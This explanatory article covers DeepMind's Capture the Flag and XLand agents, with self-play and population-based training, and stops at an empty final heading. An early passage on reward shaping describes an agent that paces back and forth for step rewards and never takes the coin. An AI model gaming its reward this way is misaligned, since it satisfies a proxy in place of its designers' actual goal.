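# DeepMind's multi-agent and open-ended learning: Capture the Flag, XLand and AdA

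## Background: learning from games, self-play and population-based training

Between 2018 and 2023 DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, trained three families of game-playing agents, each meant to handle more unfamiliar situations than the one before. The first played Capture the Flag, a team game, on maps that changed from match to match. The second practised in XLand, a simulated world that holds a vast number of small games. The third, the Adaptive Agent or AdA, had to work out the partly hidden rules of a new task within minutes. All of them started with no knowledge of how to play. The work is part of DeepMind's longer effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn whatever tasks a person can. All three projects build on older methods.

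### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error to collect more reward. In a simple invented game, the agent stands in a corridor of squares, with a coin three squares to its right. At every step, it receives an observation (such as a picture of the corridor), chooses an action (left or right) and gets a reward (1 for reaching the coin, 0 otherwise). The game ends when the agent reaches the coin. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In DeepMind's projects, the policy is a neural network that takes in observations and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) so that actions which tended to lead to more reward become more likely.

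"More reward" has an exact meaning here. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, the first report on the Capture the Flag agents, define the goal as a policy π that maximises the expected discounted return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The reward at step t is r_t, T is the last step, and E is the average over the many games that the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the coin takes it on the third move (t = 2, because the count starts at 0) and has a return of 0.9², or 0.81. An agent that takes the coin on the seventh move has a return of about 0.53. The discount therefore favours short routes without a separate rule to reward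 them.

An agent moving at random soon finds a coin three squares away, but longer games are much harder to learn from. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II must take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won or lost. A match of Capture the Flag lasts five minutes and also ends in a single win or loss, which doesn't show which actions led to it. After a loss, training makes the agent's good moves less likely along with its bad ones, and it takes a great many matches to tell them apart by their average results.

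A common remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds smaller rewards for events along the way, such as picking up a flag. Without it, an agent may not learn at all. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a baseline agent on wins and losses alone, and it learned nothing. The same kind of agent improved with hand-tuned shaping, but levelled off below strong human players.

Shaping can produce unwanted behaviour because the agent maximises a stand-in for what the designer wanted. Suppose the corridor game also gives half a point for every step towards the coin and no penalty for a step away. Walking straight to the coin yields a discounted return of about 2.17. Pacing forwards and backwards without ever taking the coin yields up to 2.63 if the game runs long enough, so a well-trained agent will pace instead of taking the coin.

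### Why games, and why several players

In a series of announcements, DeepMind explained why it worked with games. In *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) presented a game-like 3D platform for training agents. They started from the premise that "AI needs to be general", meaning that agents should handle a wide range of tasks and adapt to changing circumstances without being programmed for each. This required better agents and increasingly complex training environments. They suspected that intelligence might be easier to develop in a first-person 3D world, since animal intelligence arose in a rich physical environment and a person who had grown up in the world of Pac-Man would probably not have developed much intelligence.

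Games also had practical advantages. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, called them the perfect environment because researchers can test algorithms in them quickly and the score gives instant feedback. A year later Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, added that games are crucial benchmarks when they weren't designed for AI research and people play them well. These are good reasons to do research with games, but weaker reasons to expect the skills to transfer elsewhere. Vinyals suggested that the skills for StarCraft "could ultimately transfer to real-world tasks", but offered no supporting experiment.

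*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives a more specific argument for turning to games with several players. Its example is a solitaire version of Go in which one player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and once a learner has found it there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the same board can occupy people for millennia. An agent that trains alone can only get as clever as its environment demands, so researchers have to keep building new environments by hand, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Opponents and teammates who are also learning can do part of this work, because whenever one of them improves, the others face a new task. Leibo and colleagues call such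 a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment stays fixed while the agent improves. When the agent's teammates and opponents are also learning, a policy that used to win may start to lose even though it hasn't changed. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) described multi-agent learning as immensely difficult for this reason.

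### Self-play and the limit of AlphaZero

Self-play is the simplest way to supply an opponent that learns, because the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The best-known case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network starts with random weights. For any position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. Each game ends with a score of −1, 0 or +1. Training then moves the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the updated network plays the next games. AlphaZero thus learned from an unshaped reward given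 only at the end of each game, but unlike the Capture the Flag agents, it had the exact rules and could use them to search ahead.

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and, with small exceptions, the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate AlphaZero network for each, so each network played only one game. Training each network from scratch took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, according to *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). In the same announcement, Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems often fail on "even slightly modified tasks". By 2021 DeepMind had made this the limit to overcome. Its announcement of XLand, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), pointed out that AlphaZero could not learn another game without repeating the whole training process, and put DeepMind's own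 Capture the Flag agents in the same category.

Self-play also has weaknesses of its own, and they matter more once the game is not chess. Its attraction is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Against a hopeless opponent the agent wins whatever it does, so the results hold hardly any information about how to improve. But self-play relies on an assumption, which Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) spelled out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Write φ(v, w) for how well agent v does against agent w, with positive values for wins. A game is transitive if every agent v has a single rating f(v) such that

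$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a transitive game, an agent that beats its previous version also beats all earlier versions. This isn't true of rock-paper-scissors, which is cyclic. An agent that mostly plays rock loses to a successor that plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock, so self-play can return to where it started. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every two-player game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, so how badly self-play goes wrong depends on the game.

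DeepMind described the practical symptom as forgetting, where the agent keeps beating its latest copy but loses the ability to beat an older one. The usual remedy is to train against a mixture of past versions as well. For StarCraft II, even that did not produce strong agents, so DeepMind added opponents whose only purpose was to expose the main agent's flaws. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists the risk that basic self-play gets stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

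Self-play also narrows an agent's experience, and in a team game this applies to teammates as well as opponents. If every teammate is a copy of the agent, the agent learns to cooperate with only one style of play, and a human partner will have a different one. Jaderberg and colleagues judged self-play potentially unstable and trained a population of different agents that played with and against each other.

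### Population-based training, step by step

A population can do a second job. Every training run depends on hyperparameters, settings that the training does not itself learn. The most familiar is the learning rate, which fixes how far the weights move at each update: too high and training falls apart, too low and it crawls. Researchers used to choose such settings either by running many trainings side by side with different values and keeping the best, which wastes most of the runs, or by running one after another and adjusting in between, which takes a long time. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined the two in population-based training (PBT). Each agent in the population goes through this loop:

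1. Train for a while with the current hyperparameters.
2. Measure performance on the thing that actually matters, such as the score in complete games.
3. After enough training since the last change, compare the result with the rest of the population.
4. If the agent is among the worst, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of one of the best ("exploit").
5. Alter the copied hyperparameters a little ("explore"), then go back to training.

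In one version of population-based training for reinforcement learning, an agent in the bottom 20% copied a randomly chosen agent from the top 20%, and the algorithm then multiplied each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2. Each agent played for one million to ten million steps between comparisons. The method doesn't require a central controller, because each agent only needs access to the others' scores, weights and hyperparameters.

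Here is an example with four agents, in which the worst agent copies the best after each round. All the numbers are invented.

| Agent | Learning rate, round 1 | Score | Learning rate, round 2 | Score | Learning rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 40 | 0.0010 | 58 | 0.0010 |
| B | 0.0005 | 55 | 0.0005 | 70 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.0001 | 27 | 0.00048 |
| D | 0.0100 | 5 | 0.0006 | 74 | 0.0006 |

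After round 1, D is last, so it copies B's weights and learning rate of 0.0005, and the algorithm multiplies that rate by 1.2 to get 0.0006. D continues from B's level of skill and, with the slightly higher rate, overtakes B. After round 2, C is last, so it copies D, and the algorithm multiplies the rate by 0.8. The network that C now holds has trained at 0.0005 and then 0.0006, and it continues at 0.00048, a schedule that nobody planned.

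Changing the hyperparameters during training mattered. When Jaderberg and colleagues restarted training with PBT's final hyperparameters, the agents did worse than under full PBT. Copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters also worked less well than copying both. Compared with a random search using the same number of agents, PBT raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level on a set of 3D tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On small StarCraft II tasks the gain was slight, from 36% to 39%.

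Step 2 matters for the later projects because the measure used to decide which agents get copied can differ from the reward they train on. Agents can learn from frequent small rewards but be selected for winning, which offers a way to avoid the problem of the agent pacing in the corridor. The 2017 agents did not play against one another, however. Capture the Flag later added this by drawing teammates and opponents from the population.

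### Greed and loss of diversity

PBT selects agents by their current performance, which makes it greedy. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) showed this with the learning rate in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. Lowering the learning rate usually improves performance immediately, so PBT lowers it early, although good hand-made schedules keep it high for much of the training. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, networks that followed a PBT schedule reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. The paper's fix, which favours agents that are improving fast over agents that are already good, reached 76.5%.

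The table also shows the other weakness, which is loss of diversity. After two rounds, B, C and D all descend from the network that B had at the end of round 1, and only A has a separate history. If B's approach is a dead end, three quarters of the population share it. The 2017 experiments gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results with ten agents or fewer, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trace both weaknesses to copying too often, and report that PBT can fall behind plain random search over long runs. Copying less often protects diversity but leaves bad agents running for longer, so in their method parts of the population copy at different rates.

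PBT is still in use, now on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of a small language model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning. When training started from badly chosen settings, eight independent runs finished with an average of 40.9% correct, compared with 76.4% for the PBT population. With carefully tuned settings, the averages were 75.4% and 77.6%, and the best single models scored about the same. PBT seems mainly to protect against poor settings and unlucky runs. Xu and colleagues also made copying less frequent than in the original method, because frequent copying reduced diversity.

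### New in what respect?

Self-play and PBT make agents better at the tasks they practise, but do not guarantee that they will perform well on others. Researchers test this with held-out tasks, which they exclude from training and use only for evaluation. An agent shows zero-shot generalisation when it performs a held-out task at the first attempt, without further training.

The term doesn't specify how different the held-out task has to be. In 2018, Jaderberg and colleagues used it for agents playing Capture the Flag on new maps, after training on the same game. In 2021, DeepMind used it for games outside the training set. Handling a new map, a new goal or a new set of rules requires very different abilities, but a high score can look the same in all three cases. Comparing the scores therefore requires knowing exactly what was new to the agent at test time in each project.

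## Capture the Flag: teams of agents that learned from pixels

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents always played the same game, but the map and the other players changed from match to match, and the tests mainly varied these two things. Jaderberg and colleagues first described the agents, called "For The Win" (FTW), in a 2018 preprint. A revised version appeared in *Science* in May 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper added results for agents with slower reactions.

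### The game and its controls

The game is a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. Two teams start at opposite ends of a map, each with a flag at its base. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, carries it home and scores a capture by touching their own flag, which must be at its base. Neither team can score while each holds the other's flag. Players can tag opponents with a gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay. The carrier's team can pick the dropped flag up again, and the team that owns it can send it back to its base by touching it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

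An FTW agent received an 84 × 84 pixel colour image 15 times a second. After each image it chose one of 540 actions, each a combination of six choices: five options for turning left or right, three for looking up or down, three for sidestepping, three for moving forwards or backwards, and two each for tagging and jumping. It had no map, could not see what its teammate saw and had no communication channel. Quake's scripted bots, which served as a comparison, read the map and game state directly from the software.

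For each game, an algorithm generated a new indoor map, a maze of rooms and corridors. It also rotated the map at random so that agents couldn't navigate by the sky. Outdoor maps, with hills, rocks and cacti, came from a set of 1,000, and the researchers reserved ten of these for testing. An agent training outdoors would have seen each map hundreds of times, so the claim that every game had a new map is strictly true only indoors. The tournament with human players used indoor maps.

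### A reward that the population adjusts

Neither wins and losses alone nor hand-tuned shaping had produced an agent as good as strong human players, so the researchers gave each FTW agent its own reward and let population-based training (PBT) adjust it. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as "I picked up the flag", "my teammate captured the flag" and "I was tagged without the flag". Each agent p has a table w that converts an event ρ into a reward. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy to maximise its discounted total:

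$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, w_p(\rho_t)\right]$$

PBT changes the table, along with hyperparameters such as the learning rate, to maximise something else:

$$J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins})$$

Suppose one agent's table gives 5 points for picking up a flag and 1 for capturing it. The agent learns to run for the flag but has little incentive to carry it home. It loses to agents that get more points for captures, and PBT replaces it with a copy of a better agent, including that agent's points table. In the actual experiment, agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag early in training. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled.

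Researchers chose the 13 events behind these rewards and decided which were good and which were bad. The rewards' initial sizes were random, between 0.1 and 10, and PBT then raised or lowered them by 20% at a time, which cannot turn a penalty into a reward. The population therefore learned how much each event should count, but not whether it was desirable. In the 2019 announcement, Jaderberg and colleagues said the agents learned from "a single reinforcement signal per match", which is true only of the outer level.

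The population had 30 agents, and 1,920 games ran in parallel, each between two teams of two. Every agent played about 450,000 games, which Synced (2019) equated to roughly four years of human play. To fill a game, the system picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar strength. An opponent that the first agent would beat 83% of the time was about one seventh as likely to be picked as an evenly matched one.

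### Two speeds of memory

A single image shows little of a maze, so the agent has to remember where it has been. FTW uses two recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. The fast network updates with every image, while the slow one updates once every 5 to 20 images (0.3 to 1.3 seconds), an interval that PBT also tunes.

Each time the slow network updates, it predicts a probability distribution for an internal signal that will guide the agent's actions until the next update. The fast network computes its own version of that signal from the latest image, and training penalises the difference between the two. The agent can still react when an opponent comes round a corner, but the penalty encourages it to stick to a course of action for longer. Both networks also read from and write to a shared external memory. By the end of training, once an agent had found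 the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled memories it had stored there.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested what each component contributed by training agents without it. One comparison used "fetch", a version of the game without opponents, in which two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can in unfamiliar mazes. None of the agents in this table had practised it:

| Agent | Training partners | Source of reward | Slow network | Flags per match |
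|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Quake's points | No | 9 |
| Population | Other agents | Quake's points | No | 14 |
| FTW without slow network | Other agents | Learned table | No | 23 |
| Full FTW | Other agents | Learned table | Yes | 37 |

The scripted bots collected 14 flags, and an FTW agent trained only on fetch collected 44. The full agent had never played this variant but reached 84% of the fetch-trained agent's score. Each component helped, although fetch tests only navigation and how partners divide the work, since there is nobody to defend against. The full agent also had the highest rating in the complete game.

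### Rating players who play in teams

Chess uses Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. For Capture the Flag, the researchers assumed that a team's rating R is the sum of its members' ratings:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{blue beats red}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_{\text{blue}}-R_{\text{red}})/400}}$$

If two blue players are each rated 100 points above each red player, the teams differ by 200 points and blue wins about 76% of games. In a one-against-one game, a player with a 100-point lead would win 64% of the time.

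PBT used this formula to decide which agents should copy others, by estimating how often two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. The preprint's description of the rule is confusing. It has "the losing agent" copy the better one if an agent's estimated win probability was below 70%, but two equal agents each have a 50% chance and neither is losing. IEEE Spectrum's report on the *Science* version gave a different rule, in which the weaker agent copies if its chances of winning are less than 70% as high as the stronger one's. That corresponds to a win probability below about 41%, or a gap of about 31 rating points per player. The preprint's intended rule may instead have been that the stronger agent needed a 70% chance, which would require a gap of about 74 points. The difference matters to anyone reproducing the work, because a population loses its diversity faster when a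 smaller gap is enough to trigger copying.

### Forty players and two professional testers

For the main comparison with people, Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 participants who had played first-person video games. After two practice games against bots, each participant played seven games in randomly mixed teams of people and agents. Nobody knew which players were human, and the participants were not allowed to talk to one another. The researchers called the best eight participants (20%) "strong" and the other 32 "average".

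A pair of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Synced reported ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong humans and 1050 for average ones. By the team formula, two agents would beat two strong humans about 97% of the time. This is a large margin, but the strong humans were good players from a group of 40, not Quake professionals, so "human-level" here means better than experienced amateurs.

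Seven games also gave participants little chance to study their opponents. In a separate study, two professional games testers, who could talk freely, played as a team against two FTW agents, at first on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. The testers played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps of those routes, and coordinated their captures to avoid them. The agents had finished training and kept using the same routes. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently.

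When the map changed every game, the testers found no reliable strategy. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The preprint's main text reported only this result, and the agents' defeat on the fixed map appeared in the supplementary material. IEEE Spectrum noted that the *Science* paper did not describe the defeat either.

The agents could play well on a map they had never seen, and better than people who were also new to it. But the people could improve within hours by studying one map and one pair of opponents, while the agents had no comparable way to adapt.

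### Were the agents simply faster?

Speed and precision are an obvious alternative explanation for the agents' success. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) argued that game-playing machines often win partly because they can act in ways a human never could. They restricted their own agent to human reaction times.

FTW agents tagged opponents faster and more accurately than humans did. On average, they tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their attempts hit, compared with 48%. Humans had sharper images and finer controls, which helped at long range. They made 17% of their successful tags from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% for the agents. But in the narrow corridors of an indoor maze, quick and accurate tagging at short range probably matters more.

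Jaderberg and colleagues tried to remove the trained agents' tagging advantage by discarding some of their tags. Reducing their accuracy from 80% to 40% lowered their win rate from 100% to 90%. In a similar test, slowing their successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds made no difference, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of games.

These tests are weaker than they look. The agents played against medium-level scripted bots rather than people. Humans took 627 milliseconds on average to make a successful tag, so even the slowest agents were faster. When their accuracy was reduced to the human level, the agents beat the bots more often than humans did, but by a similar number of flags. However, the agents were not retrained with their handicap, and might have learned to compensate for it if they had been.

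The 2019 experiment dealt with several of these problems. Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable to the reaction times of human video game players. Strong humans won 21% of games against these agents and intermediate players won 12%. The exploitability testers won 30%, compared with 25% against the original agents on changing maps, so the delay seems to have helped the testers only a little. Delayed agents and humans made similar numbers of tags, but the agents still picked up and captured more flags. These results are good evidence that fast reactions were not the main reason the agents won.

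### Camping, following and a neuron for the flag

Both versions of the work describe behaviour that nobody had specifically programmed or rewarded. To find such behaviour systematically, Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second pieces, described each moment by 56 yes-or-no features (for example, whether a teammate was in the same room), and used an algorithm to sort the pieces into 32 groups. Several groups matched tactics that human players use.

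One was base camping, or waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. As Kotaku described it, one player carries the stolen flag home while the other races to the enemy base, because the flag will return there as soon as the first player scores. Only agents with the slow network camped. The behaviour was emergent, since agents earned no reward for camping itself, but it is an understandable result of rewarding captures and pick-ups, because camping makes both quicker.

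Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they mostly stopped doing so later. The 2019 announcement attributes this to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. That is plausible, since two players in the same place can't attack and defend at once, but neither the announcement nor the preprint describes an experiment that tested it. Agents also defended their home base more often late in training, as PBT increased the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag, which is a more direct clue to why that behavior changed.

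Of the training stages the researchers compared, the agents behaved most like humans after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

The researchers also tested what information the agent's network contained. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five points in time, from the recent past to the near future. For each of the resulting 200 features, they trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from the agent's internal state. The classifier for whether both flags were lying loose scored 91% for FTW and 70% for a self-play agent. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing gives 50%. The preprint calls a feature "knowledge" if a classifier can predict it this way, but a successful prediction shows only that the information is present in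 the network, and the agent may not use it.

Some single neurons represented specific facts. The preprint reports one that was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag and inactive otherwise, with at least 97% accuracy. After 45,000 games, this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. Nobody trained the network to represent this, but the game shows the status of the flags on the screen, so the agent did not have to work it out entirely from its teammate's movements. The researchers also measured which pixels most affected a neuron that tracked whether an opponent had the flag. In one situation, these were first the pixels showing the opponents and then, after an agent had tagged the carrier, the on-screen display.

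### What the tests show about cooperation

The agents played well in teams, even with teammates they had not trained with. It is harder to establish whether they cooperated, in the sense of adjusting to a particular partner. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, in 5% of such games, and took this as a sign that agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. But the Elo formula, which adds up individual skill, gives nearly the same figure. With the ratings that Synced reported, an agent and an average human should beat two agents about 4% of the time, and an agent and a strong human about 15%. The ratings come partly from the same games, so the agreement is not independent proof. Still, an agent that ignored its partner and captured flags by itself could produce a similar result, so the 5% doesn't require any special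 teamwork.

The participants' opinions are more direct evidence. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, they rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. The 2019 announcement gives no scores and doesn't describe the questions, and the preprint doesn't mention the survey. The participants didn't know who was human, which rules out a simple bias for or against machines. But a partner who captures many flags may seem collaborative just because the team is winning. Separating collaboration from skill would require comparing equally skilled partners, only some of which adapt to their teammates.

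Researchers now study this as zero-shot coordination, the ability to work with unfamiliar partners without further training. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) include partners whose behaviour is changing, and treat population-based training as a proven way to approximate a varied pool of partners like this.

### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

The testers' success on the fixed map suggested the agents might have other weaknesses that no one had noticed. Later researchers automated the search for weaknesses in game-playing agents by using reinforcement learning to train an adversary against one fixed agent. In one simulated game, the adversary had to stop its opponent from getting past, and it did so by falling over and curling into a ball. This would be a poor strategy against most opponents, but it threw this one off balance.

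AIhub reported that agents that did well against a range of normal opponents and even random ones did extremely badly against such adversaries. These failures would be difficult to find by hand, because the adversaries don't look dangerous to a human. The article recommends this kind of attack as a test for any system where safety matters. If one adversary wins 80% of games, the best possible adversary wins at least as many, so the attack gives a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is.

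In the preprint, the FTW agents faced bots, other trained agents and people, but no opponent trained to beat them. Their low rate of losses on changing maps shows that two skilled people could not find a general weakness in twelve hours, but a trained adversary might have found one. Training in a population should help prevent such weaknesses, but the 30 agents learned in the same way and copied one another, so they may have shared some. Jaderberg and colleagues listed the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as one of the method's limitations.

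DeepMind later trained agents on the full version of Quake, with more game modes, professional maps and extra equipment. In 2019 Jaderberg and colleagues reported that these agents were starting to challenge DeepMind's researchers in test matches. They also said the project's population methods were a foundation for AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent. Unlike the Capture the Flag agents, AlphaStar trained against dedicated adversaries.

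## XLand: agents trained on a vast space of games

The Capture the Flag agents could handle a new map but had only pursued one goal. To train agents for new goals, DeepMind built XLand, a simulated 3D environment in which algorithms generate both the maps and the games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) reported that agents trained in XLand could play hide and seek and a simplified Capture the Flag without having practised either game.

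### A language for goals

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the co-players' policies. The world is the starting layout of floors at different heights, ramps, movable objects in three colours, and up to three players. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point. Players know their own goals but not each other's.

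Goals consist of predicates, statements that are either true or false at any moment. XLand has four kinds: "near", "see", "on" and "hold". They apply to objects, players and coloured floors, as in "hold(me, purple sphere)". Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can offer several options joined by "or". A player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else simply see the opponent. The reward for goal g in state s is

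$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where φ_ij(s) is 1 if predicate j of option i is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only when every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 when any option is complete. The player collects this reward at each of 900 steps, which take two minutes in real time, so no score can exceed 900.

Hide and seek needs only one predicate per player. The seeker's goal is "see(me, opponent)" and the hider's is "not(see(opponent, me))", where "me" is the player who has the goal.

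Stooke and colleagues also defined how competitive a game is. They list every combination of true and false predicates, keep those that reward at least one player, and calculate the share that reward some players but not all. Suppose player 1 has to hold the yellow sphere and player 2 has to be near the yellow pyramid:

| Player 1 holds the sphere | Player 2 is near the pyramid | Who gets a reward |
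|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Player 1 |
| No | Yes | Player 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Of the three combinations that reward at least one player, two reward only one, so the competitiveness is 2/3. Hide and seek scores 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. The measure does not account for whether the players obstruct each other. In the example, both could collect rewards for most of the game without meeting.

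### More than 10^37 games

Stooke and colleagues estimate that about 200 predicates, combined into goals made of three options with three predicates each, give more than 10^37 different two-player games. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three predicates from 200, so there are roughly 2 × 10^18 ways to fill three options. Pairing two such goals, and allowing "not" in front of any predicate, takes the total past 10^37.

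This number counts combinations and is a poor measure of how varied the games are. There are about 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers to add, but someone who has learned addition can add any of them. In XLand, swapping the purple sphere for the yellow one usually creates a new game that requires the same skills. Stooke and colleagues used such recolouring to produce extra games easily. They also kept recoloured copies of test games out of training, so the agents couldn't do better on the tests by having practised these near-duplicates.

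The agents trained on only a tiny part of the space. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks and 200 billion training steps.

### A network built around the goal

An XLand agent receives a small colour image, some information about what it is holding, and its goal. The goal is a coded table of predicates, though DeepMind's announcement called it a text description. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a forum post explaining the paper, warned against thinking of the goals as language. The agent's policy never receives the reward as an input, so the agent has to recognise from the images whether it has achieved its goal.

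The network's memory processes the images without reference to the goal. Another part predicts which of the goal's predicates are true at the moment. An attention mechanism then uses the goal to select relevant information from memory, once for the whole goal and once for each option, and the network estimates how much reward each would bring. The design relies on a property of perfect play:

$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

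The value of a goal to a perfect player, V*, is at least as high for a whole goal g as for any one of its options g_i, because the player can ignore the others. If the network estimates a higher value for one option than for the whole goal, it shifts its internal state towards that option. In one test, an agent could score by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first the estimate for the floor option was higher. After about 2.5 seconds the sphere came into view, the estimate for the sphere option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere.

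### Choosing what to practise

An untrained agent scores nothing on most XLand tasks whatever it does, so it can't learn from them. An agent also learns little from tasks it has already mastered. Before training on a new task, the system therefore runs the task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task if the agent rarely gets a high score but reliably beats the random player, and the random player does badly.

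The following four cases are invented. They use thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as illustrations: the agent never scores above 450 in any run, it leads by more than 2 points in all ten runs, and a random player averages below 5.

| Task | Agent's ten scores | Random player's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a sphere in plain sight | 500 to 700 | 0 | Reject: too easy |
| Bring together three objects from three floors | All 0 | 0 | Reject: too hard |
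| Stand near any of six objects | 100 to 200 | 40 | Reject: random actions work |
| Hold a sphere hidden behind a wall | 20 to 200 | 0 | Accept |

Each agent has its own thresholds, which population-based training (PBT) copies and adjusts along with the learning rate. When an agent copies a better one, it also copies that agent's current tasks.

The outermost loop is a sequence of five generations. In the first two, agents were rewarded for achieving their goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This was meant to encourage exploration, since under the ordinary reward an agent that moves things around risks losing reward it is already collecting. Later generations went back to the ordinary reward. Each new generation started with fresh networks. For their first four billion steps, these learned partly by distillation, imitating the previous generation's best agent whenever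 they weren't already in a rewarding state. That agent also joined the pool of co-players.

### Percentiles instead of an average

Agents are hard to compare across these tasks because a good score may be 800 on one and 20 on another. A plain average would mostly reflect the tasks with high scores. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by a reference score, taken from the best mixture of agents they had already trained for that goal.

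An average of these normalised scores could still hide failures. An agent that scores 100% on four games out of ten and 0% on the other six averages 40%, which beats an agent that scores 35% on all ten. Stooke and colleagues wanted broad ability to count for more, so they sorted each agent's scores from worst to best and compared them at every percentile up to the 50th, the median. One agent counts as better only if it is at least as good at every one of these percentiles and ahead on at least one. The first agent has 0% at every percentile up to the median, so the second is better. For PBT they used only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

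The researchers also measured participation, the share of tasks in which an agent gets any reward. The test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks.

| | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent after generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Final agent, generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

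The first two generations learned to get some reward on almost every task, and the next three learned to get much more. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured relative to earlier agents, whose play was not perfect. The median of 112% therefore shows progress over DeepMind's previous agents, not how the agents compare with people.

Choosing the right tasks mattered most. In an experiment modelled on the third generation, removing the task filter cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Replacing PBT with eight independent agents lowered it by about 20%, and also replacing the goal-based network with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30%. In the first generation's conditions, agents with neither the filter nor the alternating reward learned nothing useful. Training a fifth generation also worked better than training the fourth for longer.

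### How general is "generally capable"?

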